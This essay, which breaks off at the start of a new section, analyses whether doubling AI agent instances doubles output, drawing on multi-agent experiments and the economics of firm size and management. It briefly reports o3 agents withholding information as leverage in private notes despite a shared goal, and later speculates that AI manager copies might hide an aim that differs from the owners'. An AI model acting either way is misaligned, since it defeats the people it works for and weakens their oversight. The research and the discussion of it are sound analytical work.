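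## Copying the workforce: instances on separate and shared work

A firm that doubles its staff usually has to accept less suitable people. Suppose 30 people apply for jobs, and the best would complete 30 tasks a day, the next best 29, and so on down to 1. The best ten would complete 255 tasks a day and the best twenty would complete 410, so twice as many people would do only 1.61 times as much work.

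Makler raised this case on Supply Side Liberal. Kimball would adjust the labour for quality, and he adds that a worker's quality may be specific to one firm, in which case data from outside the firm would not show it.

Instances of one model all have the same weights, so the average instance does not get worse as a company adds more. If each completes 20 tasks a day, ten complete 200 and twenty complete 400. But the company may run short of tasks that the model does well. If the second ten instances get tasks that it does badly, output per instance falls. To double output, the company needs twice as many tasks of the same kind.

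An instance that has worked on a project for a week has notes that a new instance lacks. The company can copy the notes, and the new instance needs only some chip time to read them. A new human programmer may need weeks to learn the same project, often with help from colleagues who would otherwise be writing code.

### Separate tasks

If the instances work on independent tasks, such as translating unrelated documents or answering different customers, total output is the number of instances multiplied by the output of each. Doubling both the instances and the tasks therefore doubles output. The company only has to check that the new instances have their own hardware and don't slow the old ones down.

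Some companies already run very large numbers of *agents*, which are instances that work through a task in many steps, using tools or sending messages. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that, by Anthropic's count, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time, as of August 2026. Ghaffary puts the number at over 30,000 in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). Neither figure measures what the agents produce, so the evidence doesn't show whether twice as many would do twice as much.

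Agents with separate tasks may still share a resource. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action by these agents before it goes ahead, usually within seconds. If Anthropic doubled its agents without enlarging the monitor, they might all have to wait longer. The monitor is software, so Anthropic can expand it by using more chips. But Anthropic can't copy its engineers, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck there.

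### Pairs and groups

Agents that work on the same task may need to talk to one another. With n workers, the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

so doubling a large workforce roughly quadruples the pairs. With Kimball's remedy of separate groups, which he calls "siloing", doubling the workforce only doubles the number of pairs that talk, as long as the groups stay the same size.

| Workers | Pairs if everyone talks to everyone | Pairs within groups of ten |
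|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 20 | 190 | 90 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 450 |
| 30,000 | 449,985,000 | 135,000 |

Kimball notes that people usually mention silos only to criticise them, although silos save staff from a flood of emails. He would still let groups talk to each other where it is likely to help. This contact also needs limits. If 30,000 agents worked in groups of ten, and one member of each group talked to one member of every other group, this would add about 4.5 million communicating pairs, 33 times as many as there are inside the groups.

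Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that the formula counts possible relationships, not messages. Two workers who never need each other add no coordination work, however large the organisation is.

Groups can't separate completely if one needs something that only the other can provide. Suppose one group writes the part of a program that stores customer records, and another writes the part that takes payments. They have to agree on what a customer record contains, and if either changes it, the other needs to know. If both groups need the same manual, each can have a copy, but a group that needs the other's test result has to wait until the other group produces it.

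### Twice the agents and twice the tasks

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, came close to doubling a whole team whose members depend on one another. They started with ten agents that all ran the same model and worked for 20 rounds. Each agent began with a different set of the 100 pieces of information, such as a region's sales figures. An agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces chosen at random. Agents could ask one another for missing pieces, and an agent that sent a piece also kept it. Messages were free, and a public directory listed who held what. The instructions told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

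An ideal agent requests all the pieces it needs in one round and submits its finished tasks in the next. N agents with L tasks each should therefore complete about

N × L × T/2

tasks in T rounds, which is 200 for ten agents. Output is proportional to the number of agents. When the researchers programmed this perfect play, ten agents completed 204.0 tasks on average and twenty completed 400.2. The factor is slightly below 2 because the ten agents did a little better than the formula predicts, as pieces gradually spread among them.

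The researchers also ran eight models with ten and then twenty agents. Each agent always had two tasks, so doubling the number of agents also doubled the number of tasks.

| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 27.0 | 2.29 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 2.13 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 1.82 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 1.82 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 108.4 | 1.74 |
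| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | 1.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 0.97 |
| Perfect play | 204.0 | 400.2 | 1.96 |

Six of the eight models less than doubled their output, but the averages are imprecise. For each model, we can calculate the range of factors consistent with the paper's 95% confidence intervals. Only Claude Sonnet 4 (1.30 to 1.82) and Gemini-2.5-Pro (1.72 to 1.91) have ranges entirely below 2. DeepSeek-R1's range runs from 0.39 to 2.22, so chance could explain why its output didn't grow. The factors above 2, for o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, aren't evidence of increasing returns either, because their ranges extend down to 1.50 and 1.69.

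The paper emphasises a much steeper fall in "pipeline efficiency", but its ten-agent and twenty-agent figures measure different things. It defines pipeline efficiency as the share of tasks that agents submit once they hold all the required pieces, and reports a fall from 95.4% with ten agents to 46.8% with twenty for o3-mini, and from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. However, each twenty-agent figure equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400. If the ten-agent output is likewise divided by 200, the fall is from 51.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini and from 80.5% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

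The researchers left all other settings unchanged, so the twenty agents apparently shared the same 100 pieces of information, starting with about five each instead of ten. This probably made little difference, because information is nonrival here and output under perfect play nearly doubled with the same stock. On average, an agent with ten pieces lacks 3.6 of the four that a task needs, and an agent with five lacks 3.8.

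Coordination is a more likely cause. Each agent had 19 others to deal with instead of 9, and Claude Sonnet 4's messages per task rose from 3.5 to 5.9. The paper also cites the larger number of possible actions each agent had to consider as a cause.

An operator could avoid this loss by copying all 100 pieces for a second team of ten. Based on the ten-agent figures, two separate Claude Sonnet 4 teams would complete 264 tasks, compared with 203.6 for the team of twenty. The factor of 1.54 therefore results from combining the teams and does not contradict the replication argument.

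Separating the teams would fail if nobody could copy the information and each team had only half of it. Only about 6% of tasks would then have all four of their pieces within one team. Because an agent gets a new task only when it finishes an old one, nearly every agent would soon be stuck on an impossible task, and work would almost stop.

### Identical agents that don't help each other

Even the ten-agent teams mostly fell far short of perfect play, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Yadav and colleagues looked for the cause by automating each side of the exchange in turn. When software answered every request, teams of o3 agents completed 193.6 tasks. When software made the requests and the agents decided whether to answer, they completed 31.0, about as few as without any help. The o3 agents could do the tasks but often failed to send what others needed.

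Agents also wrote private notes before they acted. A phrase search found talk of withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it had nothing to gain by bargaining.

Small changes helped. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent raised o3's output from 34.4 tasks to 100.0. Telling agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit immediately raised GPT-5-mini's average output from 78.7 (given as 75.2 elsewhere in the paper) to 156.8. The researchers tested these remedies only with ten agents, so we don't know how much of the loss at twenty agents they would recover. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better.

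### More agents on one project

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Frederick Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from this warning and measures how much faster a team of agents finishes a fixed project. Each project had 20 coding subtasks, such as the parts of a mathematics library, which the researchers assigned in advance to between one and five agents.

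The projects came in three versions, each with 20 subtasks. In the parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten were independent and the other ten formed a chain, each depending on the one before. In the serial version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers treated 90%, 50% and 20% of the work as divisible, and Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup for each share.

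| Version | Divisible share | 2 agents | 5 agents | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10 |
| Mixed | 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Serial | 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Teams gained most on the parallel version and almost nothing on the serial one. Even on the parallel version, their typical speedup of 2.19 was significantly below the limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the gap, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short. When agents chose their own subtasks in a further experiment, the researchers reported conflicting changes, extra messages and delays caused by slow agents.

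These experiments added workers but kept the work fixed, so they do not measure returns to scale. Suppose one agent takes ten hours to complete a mixed project. Five agents working together need at least six hours per project, so five projects would take them at least 30 hours. If each agent takes a whole project, all five are finished after ten hours. Serial work therefore replicates just as well as parallel work. Working together does finish the first project up to four hours sooner.

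### When more agents do worse

Adding agents to one job can worsen the result as well as slow the work. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had between one and eight copies of a model discuss exam questions. The model wrote different personalities and areas of expertise for the agents. They spoke in turn for three rounds, reading everything that came before, and then the first agent gave the final answer.

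With larger models, accuracy often rose and then fell as the team grew. On abstract algebra questions, teams of Qwen2.5-72B agents were right 60.78% of the time with two members, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. More agents also produce a longer discussion, which might itself lower accuracy. To rule this out, the researchers added meaningless text in this test so that teams of every size had the same amount to read, and accuracy still rose and then fell.

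The exact position of the peak is uncertain because there were only 17 algebra questions, each asked three times. The three percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. But accuracy declined similarly in other subjects and with another method of discussion. With that method, Llama-3.1-70B scored 75% in algebra with four or five agents and 50% with six. Smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, got worse as agents joined.

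Larger discussions also require more reading. In three rounds, four agents write 12 messages and eight agents write 24. If each agent reads all the earlier messages before writing a new one, the team of four reads 66 messages in total and the team of eight reads 276, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the reading.

Li and colleagues added workers but still gave the team only one question. An operator with eight agents could form two teams of four and give each its own question. At the measured accuracies, the two teams would produce 1.45 correct answers on average in the time that one team of eight produces 0.65. A discussion can add information only if its members have something different to contribute. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the number of such members from a small trial.

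Wu and colleagues also kept the work fixed, but measured how many tokens it consumed. They had between one and 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using a version of Kimi K2. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose. The paper describes the region around eight agents as the most efficient.

Tokens per agent are a poor guide to efficiency when the job stays the same size, because each agent naturally does less of the job as the team grows. Suppose building an application takes W tokens of work, and each pair of agents uses k tokens on messages. Tokens per agent are then

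W/n + k(n − 1)/2

The number of tokens per agent is lowest when n is the square root of 2W/k, so if the minimum is at eight agents, W is 32k. A single agent would then use 32k tokens, while eight would use 60k, including 28k for messages. The team that looks most efficient would use nearly twice as many tokens as a single agent to build the same application. Total tokens also kept rising with team size in Wu and colleagues' measurements. A larger team may still be worth the extra tokens if it finishes sooner or does better work, but the number of tokens per agent doesn't measure speed or quality.

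They also designed a team in which a coordinator assigns the work and relays most messages. If it relayed all of them, a team of eight would need 7 links instead of 28. The team used about as many tokens as other systems and produced work of competitive quality, but took longer.

### One budget for several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, which combined six sets of tasks, five ways of organising agents and up to nine models. Only the number of agents increased, because a team did the same work as a single agent and its members had to divide the same total computing budget among themselves.

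The researchers tried four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked alone and a program joined their results without comparing them. In the others, agents debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The table gives the average success rate of a single agent on each set of tasks, and the relative change from that rate for the worst and best kinds of team.

| Tasks | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
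|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could study a company's official filings while others looked at the news and its operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft, a building game, takes a few steps that must happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. The agents then used part of their shared budget to tell one another what they had found.

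Teams also took more turns to finish. A single agent needed 7.2 on average, while a team with both a coordinator and debate needed 44.3. With about 4,800 reasoning tokens for each attempt, the single agent could spend about 670 tokens on a turn and the team only about 110. The researchers fitted this formula for the total number of turns taken by n agents:

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 51 turns for five agents and 157 for ten, so doubling the team roughly triples the turns. The estimate for ten is an extrapolation, because the researchers fitted the formula to smaller teams.

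In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of the older Gemini-2.0 Flash improved as they grew to seven agents, then got worse. Gemini-2.5 Pro teams with a coordinator gained little beyond five agents, and its debating teams peaked at a smaller size than Flash's.

The paper also reports, as its most robust finding, that adding agents tends to do harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. However, the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. The rule did fit 15 of 16 cases on software repair and command-line work, so it may be useful, but the exact threshold is doubtful.

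These results bear on divisibility more than on replication. Giving each of four agents a quarter of the budget tests whether a process still works at a quarter of its size, and Minecraft crafting clearly doesn't. Replication would give each agent a full budget and its own item to craft. Four agents would then use four times as many tokens as one agent and craft about four times as many items.

### Copying the team

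If a team does best at a certain size, that size is its minimum efficient scale, and the company can grow by copying the team. The best size varies with the job and the measure. It was about four for Li and colleagues' algebra questions and seven for Gemini-2.0 Flash in Kim and colleagues' test. A company with 30,000 agents could form 3,750 teams of eight. Adding another 3,750 teams would double its output if each new team had its own job.

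Teams that each build a separate application need no contact, but when a job such as an operating system is too large for one team, the teams that share it have to make their parts fit together. Copying a team of eight adds eight workers who can coordinate with one another, but someone still has to decide how to divide the system between the two teams and which team should change its part when the parts conflict.

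## Copying the management

Economists have long suspected that a firm can't double its management. It can hire as many supervisors as it likes to check that people are working, but in *The Equilibrium of the Firm* (1934) the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that only a single mind can coordinate the firm, because coordinating means weighing each decision against all the others the firm has made or is likely to make. A firm that doubles everything else still has one coordinator, so its cost per unit eventually rises.

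Kaldor allowed one exception. If prices, methods and customers all stayed the same, a firm could grow without limit, because it needs coordination only to adjust to change.

Economists also had a theoretical reason to want a limit on firm size. Aslanbeigui and Naples's *Scissors or Horizon* (1997) traces the debate over returns to scale between 1926 and 1942. If all firms have constant returns and the same costs, each can produce any amount at the market price, and the theory can't predict any firm's size. If one firm has lower costs, it takes over the industry. A coordinator whom no firm can duplicate would prevent both outcomes, but economists had little evidence for this idea. Canback's *Limits of Firm Size* quotes the economist Frank Knight's remark that economists often referred to diminishing returns to management but seldom discussed them scientifically.

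Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why one big firm does not produce everything. He argued that firms exist because using the market is costly. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, whereas an entrepreneur can direct employees. But as a firm takes on more transactions, each additional one may cost more to organise, and the entrepreneur may put resources to the wrong use more often. Coase thought these two effects were probably what economists meant by "diminishing returns to management". The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. It reaches that point sooner if its activities are far apart or unlike one another, or if prices are likely to change.

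Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, made management an explicit input. In his model people differ in managerial talent, and a firm, as Garicano summarises it, is one manager together with the capital and labour under her control. Suppose that a manager with X units of other inputs produces X^0.85 units of output. If M equally talented managers divide the other inputs equally, they produce

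M × (X/M)^0.85 = M^0.15 × X^0.85

Doubling X alone multiplies output by 1.80, while doubling both X and the number of managers, M, doubles it. If X grows a hundredfold and M stays the same, output grows only fiftyfold. Kimball accepts the rising part of the textbook cost curve if the curve is read as showing cost per top-level manager.

Small differences in talent have large effects in this example. If a manager gets 10% more output than an average manager from the same inputs, and her firm can buy inputs at constant prices, its most profitable size is 89% larger than that of an average manager's firm. A company that could copy its best manager would therefore gain much more than 10%.

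### What gets lost between layers

A manager can direct only a limited number of people, called the *span of control*, so a large firm needs managers of managers. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that firms lose some control with every layer of management they add. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote his two reasons at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015).

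One reason is that messages change as people pass them on. Williamson cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which 18 people each redrew the previous person's drawing. The series began with an owl and ended with a recognisable cat. The other is that the top manager was already fully occupied before the firm grew, so to learn anything about the new parts, the manager has to give up some detail about the old ones.

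If 90% of an instruction survives one layer and 95% of the remainder survives the next, 85.5% of it reaches the workers. Williamson assumed that the same fraction, α, survives every layer. With a span of control s and n layers of managers, a firm has sⁿ workers, and they produce as much as

(αs)ⁿ

workers who did exactly what the top manager intended. Suppose that α is 0.9, the span is 10, a perfectly directed worker makes $150 worth of goods a day, and the firm pays everyone, including managers, $100 a day.

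| Layers of managers | Workers | Managers | Output | Pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | $1,350 | $1,100 | $250 |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | $12,150 | $11,100 | $1,050 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 111 | $109,350 | $111,100 | −$1,750 |

The firm does best with two layers. Ten separate firms of that size would employ 1,000 workers and together earn $10,500 a day. Putting one more manager in charge of all ten would turn this profit into a loss of $1,750 a day.

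Some economists have disputed the mechanism. In a 1980 model by Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, monitoring keeps errors under control, so organisations can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the model because monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than the original. But their objection matters only if each person has to rely on the previous person's version of an instruction, and a worker who can read the top manager's original does not.

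### Why not leave the parts alone?

The owner of all ten firms in the example could avoid the loss by not managing them. Williamson raised this as a puzzle in a 1985 book and restated it in *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988). Suppose a manufacturer buys its supplier and tells it to carry on as before, except on the few occasions when a direct order would benefit the two together. The combined firm would never do worse than the separate ones and would sometimes do better. By this reasoning, firms should keep merging until only one is left.

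Williamson called this policy *selective intervention*. It amounts to the replication argument plus a manager who intervenes only when that helps. Foss (2006) describes it in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* as one big firm "replicating small firms". Econlib attributes a similar puzzle to the economist Robin Hanson, who asks why a small firm would ever have an advantage when the head of a large firm can choose to decentralise it.

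Williamson answers that nobody can rely on the promise to leave the supplier alone. Before the sale, the supplier's owner keeps its profits and has good reason to maintain its machines. After the sale, the machines belong to the parent company, so a manager whose pay depends on the unit's profits has less reason to protect them and can raise profits for a while by skimping on maintenance. The parent company controls the accounts, so it can lower the price it pays for the unit's parts and take the profit for itself. It can also interfere for its own benefit and claim that an emergency required it.

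He compares the parent to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. If Odysseus had told the crew to untie him if the ship was in danger, they could not have known whether to believe him when he said that it was. A court might settle such a dispute between two firms, but courts rarely enforce promises within a firm. Companies therefore link managers' pay less closely to the profits of their own units and supervise the managers more, which makes the merged firm more bureaucratic than its parts were.

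Williamson mentions that General Motors tried to avoid this by making an unusual effort to keep strong incentives at EDS, a computer services firm it had bought. The two ended up in long disputes over the prices EDS could charge its parent. Foss studied the hearing-aid maker Oticon, which experimented with a very flat, decentralised organisation. In *More on Selective Intervention* (Judgment Calls), he recalls that management's interventions made the experiment hard to sustain.

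Foss accepts that these problems exist but doubts that they make selective intervention impossible. He points out that most of them are costs of merging two firms, not costs of intervening. Independent firms also break promises, and where courts are weak, a single owner may keep promises better than a trading partner. The best size for a firm then depends on whether promises broken within a firm cost more than promises broken between firms.

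### Franchising

A commenter called mike argued on Supply Side Liberal that a chain with 2,000 locations franchises them, giving up ownership, because it needs local managers who care. This suggests that the chain would otherwise have decreasing returns. Kimball was delighted with the example but drew the opposite conclusion. Franchising lets a chain replicate owners as well as buildings, so from headquarters' point of view, the franchisees are one more input.

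The two descriptions are compatible. If a chain doubles its outlets but puts hired managers in the new ones, it has not duplicated the owner's attention, so output may not fully double. If it finds an equally good owner for each new outlet, output can double. Franchising also eases Williamson's problem, because the franchisee keeps the outlet's profits and can sue if the chain breaks the contract.

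A chain can keep growing with only one headquarters because a good plan is nonrival. The photocopying chain that Winter and colleagues studied could give its thousandth outlet the same plan as its first. Headquarters has to do more work only when new outlets need different plans or raise problems that the existing plan does not cover.

### When the manager is a model

An AI company could copy the manager. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy of emulated human minds, which employers can copy with their skills intact. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea to AI models that can do anything a person can. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could write the strategy for every product and review every change to the company's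 code. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything they saw. Patel is only 25% sure that automated firms will work roughly like this.

The proposal would relax several of the limits above. In the example based on Lucas's model, M would no longer depend on how many good managers a firm could find. With enough chips, the firm could add managers in proportion to everything else, each as talented as the best. Copying could also reduce control loss between layers. If α rose from 0.9 to 0.99 in Williamson's example, a firm with ten layers of managers and ten billion workers would still make a profit, so in practice control loss would no longer limit its size.

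Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that AI agents can exchange and process information almost instantly, so firms might grow larger and enter more industries. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models coordination through the change in a firm's productivity as its workforce grows. It describes a force within AI firms that could break the limit Coase identified on firm size. It also distinguishes people, whose abilities complement one another, from "monolithic AI copies".

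*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) reaches a more limited conclusion because it assumes that people still have to make some decisions. AI reduces the routine part of the time a manager spends on each subordinate, but not the part, f, that needs human judgment. As AI improves, the span of control rises towards a limit of 1/f. Suppose each subordinate takes 10% of a manager's time, and 8 of those 10 percentage points are routine. The manager can direct ten people at first, and at most 50 once AI does all the routine work.

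Even a limited increase in the span can matter a great deal, because it applies at every layer. If the span in Williamson's example rises from 10 to 50 and α stays at 0.9, the most profitable firm has three layers of managers instead of two, and 125,000 workers instead of 100.

Cheaper management doesn't necessarily lead to larger firms, because AI may also make it cheaper to use the market. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market by more than the cost of organising. Suppose a firm's nth transaction costs n cents to organise internally, while any transaction on the market costs $10. The firm organises 1,000 transactions itself. If AI halves the internal cost, it organises 2,000. But if AI also reduces the market cost to $2.50, it organises only 500. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that AI will break firms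 up in fields that change quickly, because market costs there will fall faster than control improves.

Patel does not expect a single firm to take over the economy either. A company needs profits and losses as an outside test of whether its internal plans work, and a very large company could lose touch with that test.

### Two managers, two plans

Kaldor's objection applies to copied managers too. Suppose one instance of a model runs a company's coding service and another runs its translation service. They have the same weights but read different reports. The company has 1,000 spare chips, and each manager reasonably concludes that its own service could use 700 of them well. Neither has compared the two uses. A third manager with a third service would only add another request for chips.

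Both instances could read all the reports, but then either could have made the decision alone. If they reach the same plan, the second copy adds nothing. If chance leads them to different plans, the company still has to choose one. Copying the manager lets a company make more decisions at once, but it does not let any one instance compare more things.

The company could let one instance decide and give it more computing power. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for its central AI, which could explore many more alternatives before choosing. This would enlarge one manager rather than add a second, so the replication argument is no reason to expect that doubling its computing power would make the plan twice as good.

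A faster manager would get around Kaldor's objection better than a second manager would, because it could make more comparisons in the same time. But adding chips increases the number of instances more easily than the speed of each instance, as LMSYS found when it served one user at a time.

The central instance can also read only a limited amount at a time. Suppose that 30,000 agents each write a daily report of 1,000 tokens, and that the central instance can hold a million tokens. The reports come to 30 million tokens, so other instances have to condense them to a thirtieth of their length and decide what to leave out. Computers can, however, pass an instruction through any number of layers without changing a word, and any agent can check the original. AI can therefore almost eliminate the distortion of messages between layers, which is one cause of Williamson's control loss, but attention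 at the top is still limited.

Patel expects the central model to incorporate what its copies have learned more directly, perhaps through changes to its weights. That might make summaries unnecessary, but combining separately trained models takes a lot of resources and loses some of what they learned.

Managers also need to know something that their staff do not. In a model that Garicano published in 2000, and which Geerolf describes, managers help workers with problems they can't solve, and the managers' limited time caps the size of the firm. If worker and manager are instances of the same AI model, the manager may be no better at a hard problem than the worker who asked for help, though it can still be useful if it has more information or more time to think.

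### An agreed rule

A company can also coordinate its managers with a rule instead of a central decision-maker. For example, it could let the coding and translation managers bid for the spare chips out of fixed budgets. At $2 per chip-hour, each wants 700 chips. At $3, one wants 600 and the other 400, which together use up the spare chips, so the company stops raising the price. Neither manager has to know anything about the other's service. Coase observed that a department store can likewise let its departments bid for floor space instead of assigning it.

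A company can write such a rule once and give it to any number of managers. But bidding works well only when managers compete for something they can divide. It doesn't help two teams agree on what a customer record should contain, because they need to use the same definition. The company could decide in advance that the team in charge of the database always chooses. That would end the argument, but the choice could be bad in a case nobody foresaw.

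Someone has to revise the rules as circumstances change, and Kaldor thought that change was the only reason to need coordination. Exact replication creates very little of this work. If a company opens a second customer-service centre with the same kind of customers and the same software, the existing plan covers it. But a company that doubles in size by entering a new industry faces new decisions that may conflict with the old ones. A single point of decision is therefore a serious limit on a company that wants to do many connected things, but only a weak limit on exact replication.

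### Copies with the same goals

Patel argues that a firm of copies has no *principal-agent problem*, which arises when someone who acts for another has different interests. Williamson's theory supports part of this claim. In *The Logic of Economic Organization*, he notes that contractual problems disappear if people are not opportunistic, meaning that they don't use deceit to pursue their own interests. The problems would also disappear if people could foresee and work out everything.

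If copies of the same model managed the manufacturer and its supplier, and both wanted only to increase the company's total profit, the supplier's manager would have no reason to neglect the machines, and the manufacturer's manager would have no reason to manipulate the accounts. The company wouldn't need to motivate either manager with a share of the unit's profits. Selective intervention would go wrong only through honest mistakes. The company would also have less need for franchising, since it could have a manager who cares at every location without selling the locations.

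Shared goals should also help information travel upwards. McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, show that when information is dispersed among the members of a firm, production is inefficient even if everyone behaves rationally. The inefficiency grows with the distance between the person who has the information and the one who decides. A copy that shares its superior's goals does not gain by withholding information, as a person might.

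However, copies of a model don't automatically share a goal. If a company tells each copy to maximise its own division's profit, their aims conflict even though they have the same instruction. Suppose the coding manager can earn another $100 by taking chips that would have earned $150 in translation. A manager who cares only about coding will take them. Even a common instruction may not be enough, since some agents in Yadav and colleagues' tests withheld information despite having one.

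A manager who does care about total profit still has to know about the $150. Companies often set targets for each division because a manager can see the results of one division more easily than the effects on all the others. Replacing those targets with a common goal removes the conflict but means each decision requires more information. Williamson stated that control loss occurs even when subordinates have the same objectives as their superiors.

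Owners also have to trust the copies. Patel expects the principal-agent problem between an automated firm and its shareholders to get worse, because the AI managers would know almost everything about the company while shareholders would know as little as they do now. Human managers with rival interests sometimes expose one another. If thousands of copies share an aim that differs from the owners', perhaps none of them would have a reason to report it. Owners can guard against this by approving important decisions themselves, but then the company can make those decisions only as fast as its owners can review them, however many managers it copies.

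## Copies that make the same mistakes

A hundred instances of one model are equally capable because they share the same weights, but those weights also contain whatever the model has learned wrongly. If the weights reflect a tax rule that the government has since repealed, every instance is likely to apply it. A hundred human accountants have different misunderstandings, so if one of them applies a tax rule wrongly, a colleague will often notice.

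The instances won't give identical answers, because a model usually picks each token partly at random. Asking several instances helps to remove errors that come from an unlucky pick, but it helps much less with errors that come from the weights.

### How many copies count

Suppose N copies answer the same question, each with probability p of being right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The variance of one score, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is p(1 − p). If the copies err independently, the variance of their average score is p(1 − p)/N, so adding copies makes the average vary less.

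Now let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two copies. It is 0 if their errors have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the total score then has two parts. The N copies contribute p(1 − p) each, and the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contribute ρp(1 − p) each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

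A smaller group of independent copies would have the same variance. The size of that group is the effective number of copies:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) traces this correction to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for surveys. People in the same household tend to answer alike, so interviewing several of them provides less information than interviewing the same number of strangers.

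| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 23.3 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 37.7 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit, 1/ρ | 100 | 10 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the copies from 30 to 60 raises the effective number by only 13%. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small team, would make 30,000 agents equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones.

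### Independent on one question, alike across many

Researchers often treat repeated answers from one model as independent. This is compatible with copies making the same mistakes, because errors can be independent on each question and still be correlated across a set of questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on four-fifths of questions, and only a 30% chance on the remaining fifth, which touch on a weakness. On any particular question, one copy's error doesn't change another's chance of error. But if we pick a question at random without knowing which kind it is, each copy has a 22% chance of being wrong, and once we learn that one copy was wrong, the chance for the next rises to 48%. The correlation between two copies' errors is zero on each question and about 0.34 across all of them.

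Bay and Yearick estimated both correlations for a one-billion-parameter model that answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, in five separate runs. The correlation was about 0.0007 on a single problem and 0.40 across problems. With a correlation of 0.40, any number of answers to one problem gives no more information about the model's general accuracy than 2.5 independent answers would.

That limit is on how precisely the answers measure the model's accuracy. A majority vote has a different limit. In the example above, if each question has two possible answers, a large vote gets four-fifths of the questions right and the weak fifth wrong, for a total of 80%, compared with 78% for a single copy. If copies were instead right 60% of the time on the weak questions, a large enough vote would get nearly everything right, although the errors would still be correlated. The accuracy of a vote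 therefore can't be predicted from the correlation alone. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that voting approaches the truth if shared causes never push the copies below even odds, and that extra votes can't help where they do.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. In the mathematics test, a single answer was right about 27% of the time, and the most common answer was right 45% of the time. Nearly all of that gain came from the first 64 answers.

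### Thirty agents and one or two opinions

Copies can become even more alike when they see one another's answers. Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna tested this in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann's 1913 finding that people pulling a rope each contributed less as the group grew.

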